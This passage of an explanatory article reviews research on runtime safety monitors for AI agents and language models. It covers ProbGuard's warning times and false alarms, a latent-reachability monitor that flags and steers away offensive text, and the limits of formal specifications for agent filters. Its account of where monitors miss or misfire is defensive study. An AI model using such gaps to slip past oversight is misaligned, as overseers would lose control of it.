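Halting prevented most violations but also most of the useful work. In the stove example, halting could cause the violation if the robot stops outside the kitchen.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on driving software that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in the safe test runs, although one warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but every safe run set off an alarm. They learned each model from 30 runs, but their formal guarantee would require at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks.

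### Reachability inside the model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same mathematics to the text itself. Each new token is a step, and the state is the list of numbers one of the model's inner layers computes for the latest token. A failure occurs when a separate classifier rates the text so far as offensive. A small network learns the safety value of each state, again with the 2019 update, and flags offensive text 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average.

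When the value is too low, the method shifts the model's internal activations to raise it. For prompts that would otherwise have produced offensive text, this made the response acceptable 54% of the time with Falcon-7B and 85% with Qwen2-1.5B, with three other models in between. The responses usually fit the prompt less well.

For Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of unsafe responses but also 25% of safe ones. On one test set, about 14% of this model's responses were unsafe. At that rate, six in ten alarms would be false.

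The network learns only what the model will write if nobody intervenes, so Karnik and Bansal's description of a flagged response as inevitably harmful is too strong. Their steering results show that many flagged responses can still be steered away from harm. The theory also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, whereas chatbots usually choose with some randomness.

### What is lost in the move from physics to software

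Researchers have not agreed on what to use as the state of a language-model agent. Position and speed are enough to predict how a car will brake, and any two engineers would choose them. For language-model agents, Baheri and Wei use a few facts, Pandya and colleagues use a text description, and Karnik and Bansal use the activations in one layer of the model. Each choice leaves out some information, and no law of physics shows whether that information matters.

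**The disturbance has no natural bound.** A designer can use the strongest gust on record as a bound on wind, but a web page can contain any text. If the designer allows every possible reply, the robust feasible set may contain little more than states in which the agent does nothing. Baheri and Wei avoid this by limiting each reply's effect to a few facts, but the designer must then decide which results to list as possible.

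**Specifications are hard to write.** The shopping rule only requires subtracting the total from the budget, but few rules are so simple. Karnik and Bansal had to define offensive text with a classifier trained on tweets. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes storing rules as signed records that software checks before every critical action, but says that this does not make every human norm formally complete. MONA uses a reviewer's judgement instead of a formula, so it misses whatever the reviewer fails to foresee.

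Users also add rules while the agent is working, whereas a car's designer can write the collision rule once and test it for years. The agent's filter therefore has to translate each new instruction into a formal rule during the task. STAR-Guard uses a language model for this, and if the model translates an instruction incorrectly, the program that checks each call will consistently enforce the wrong rule.
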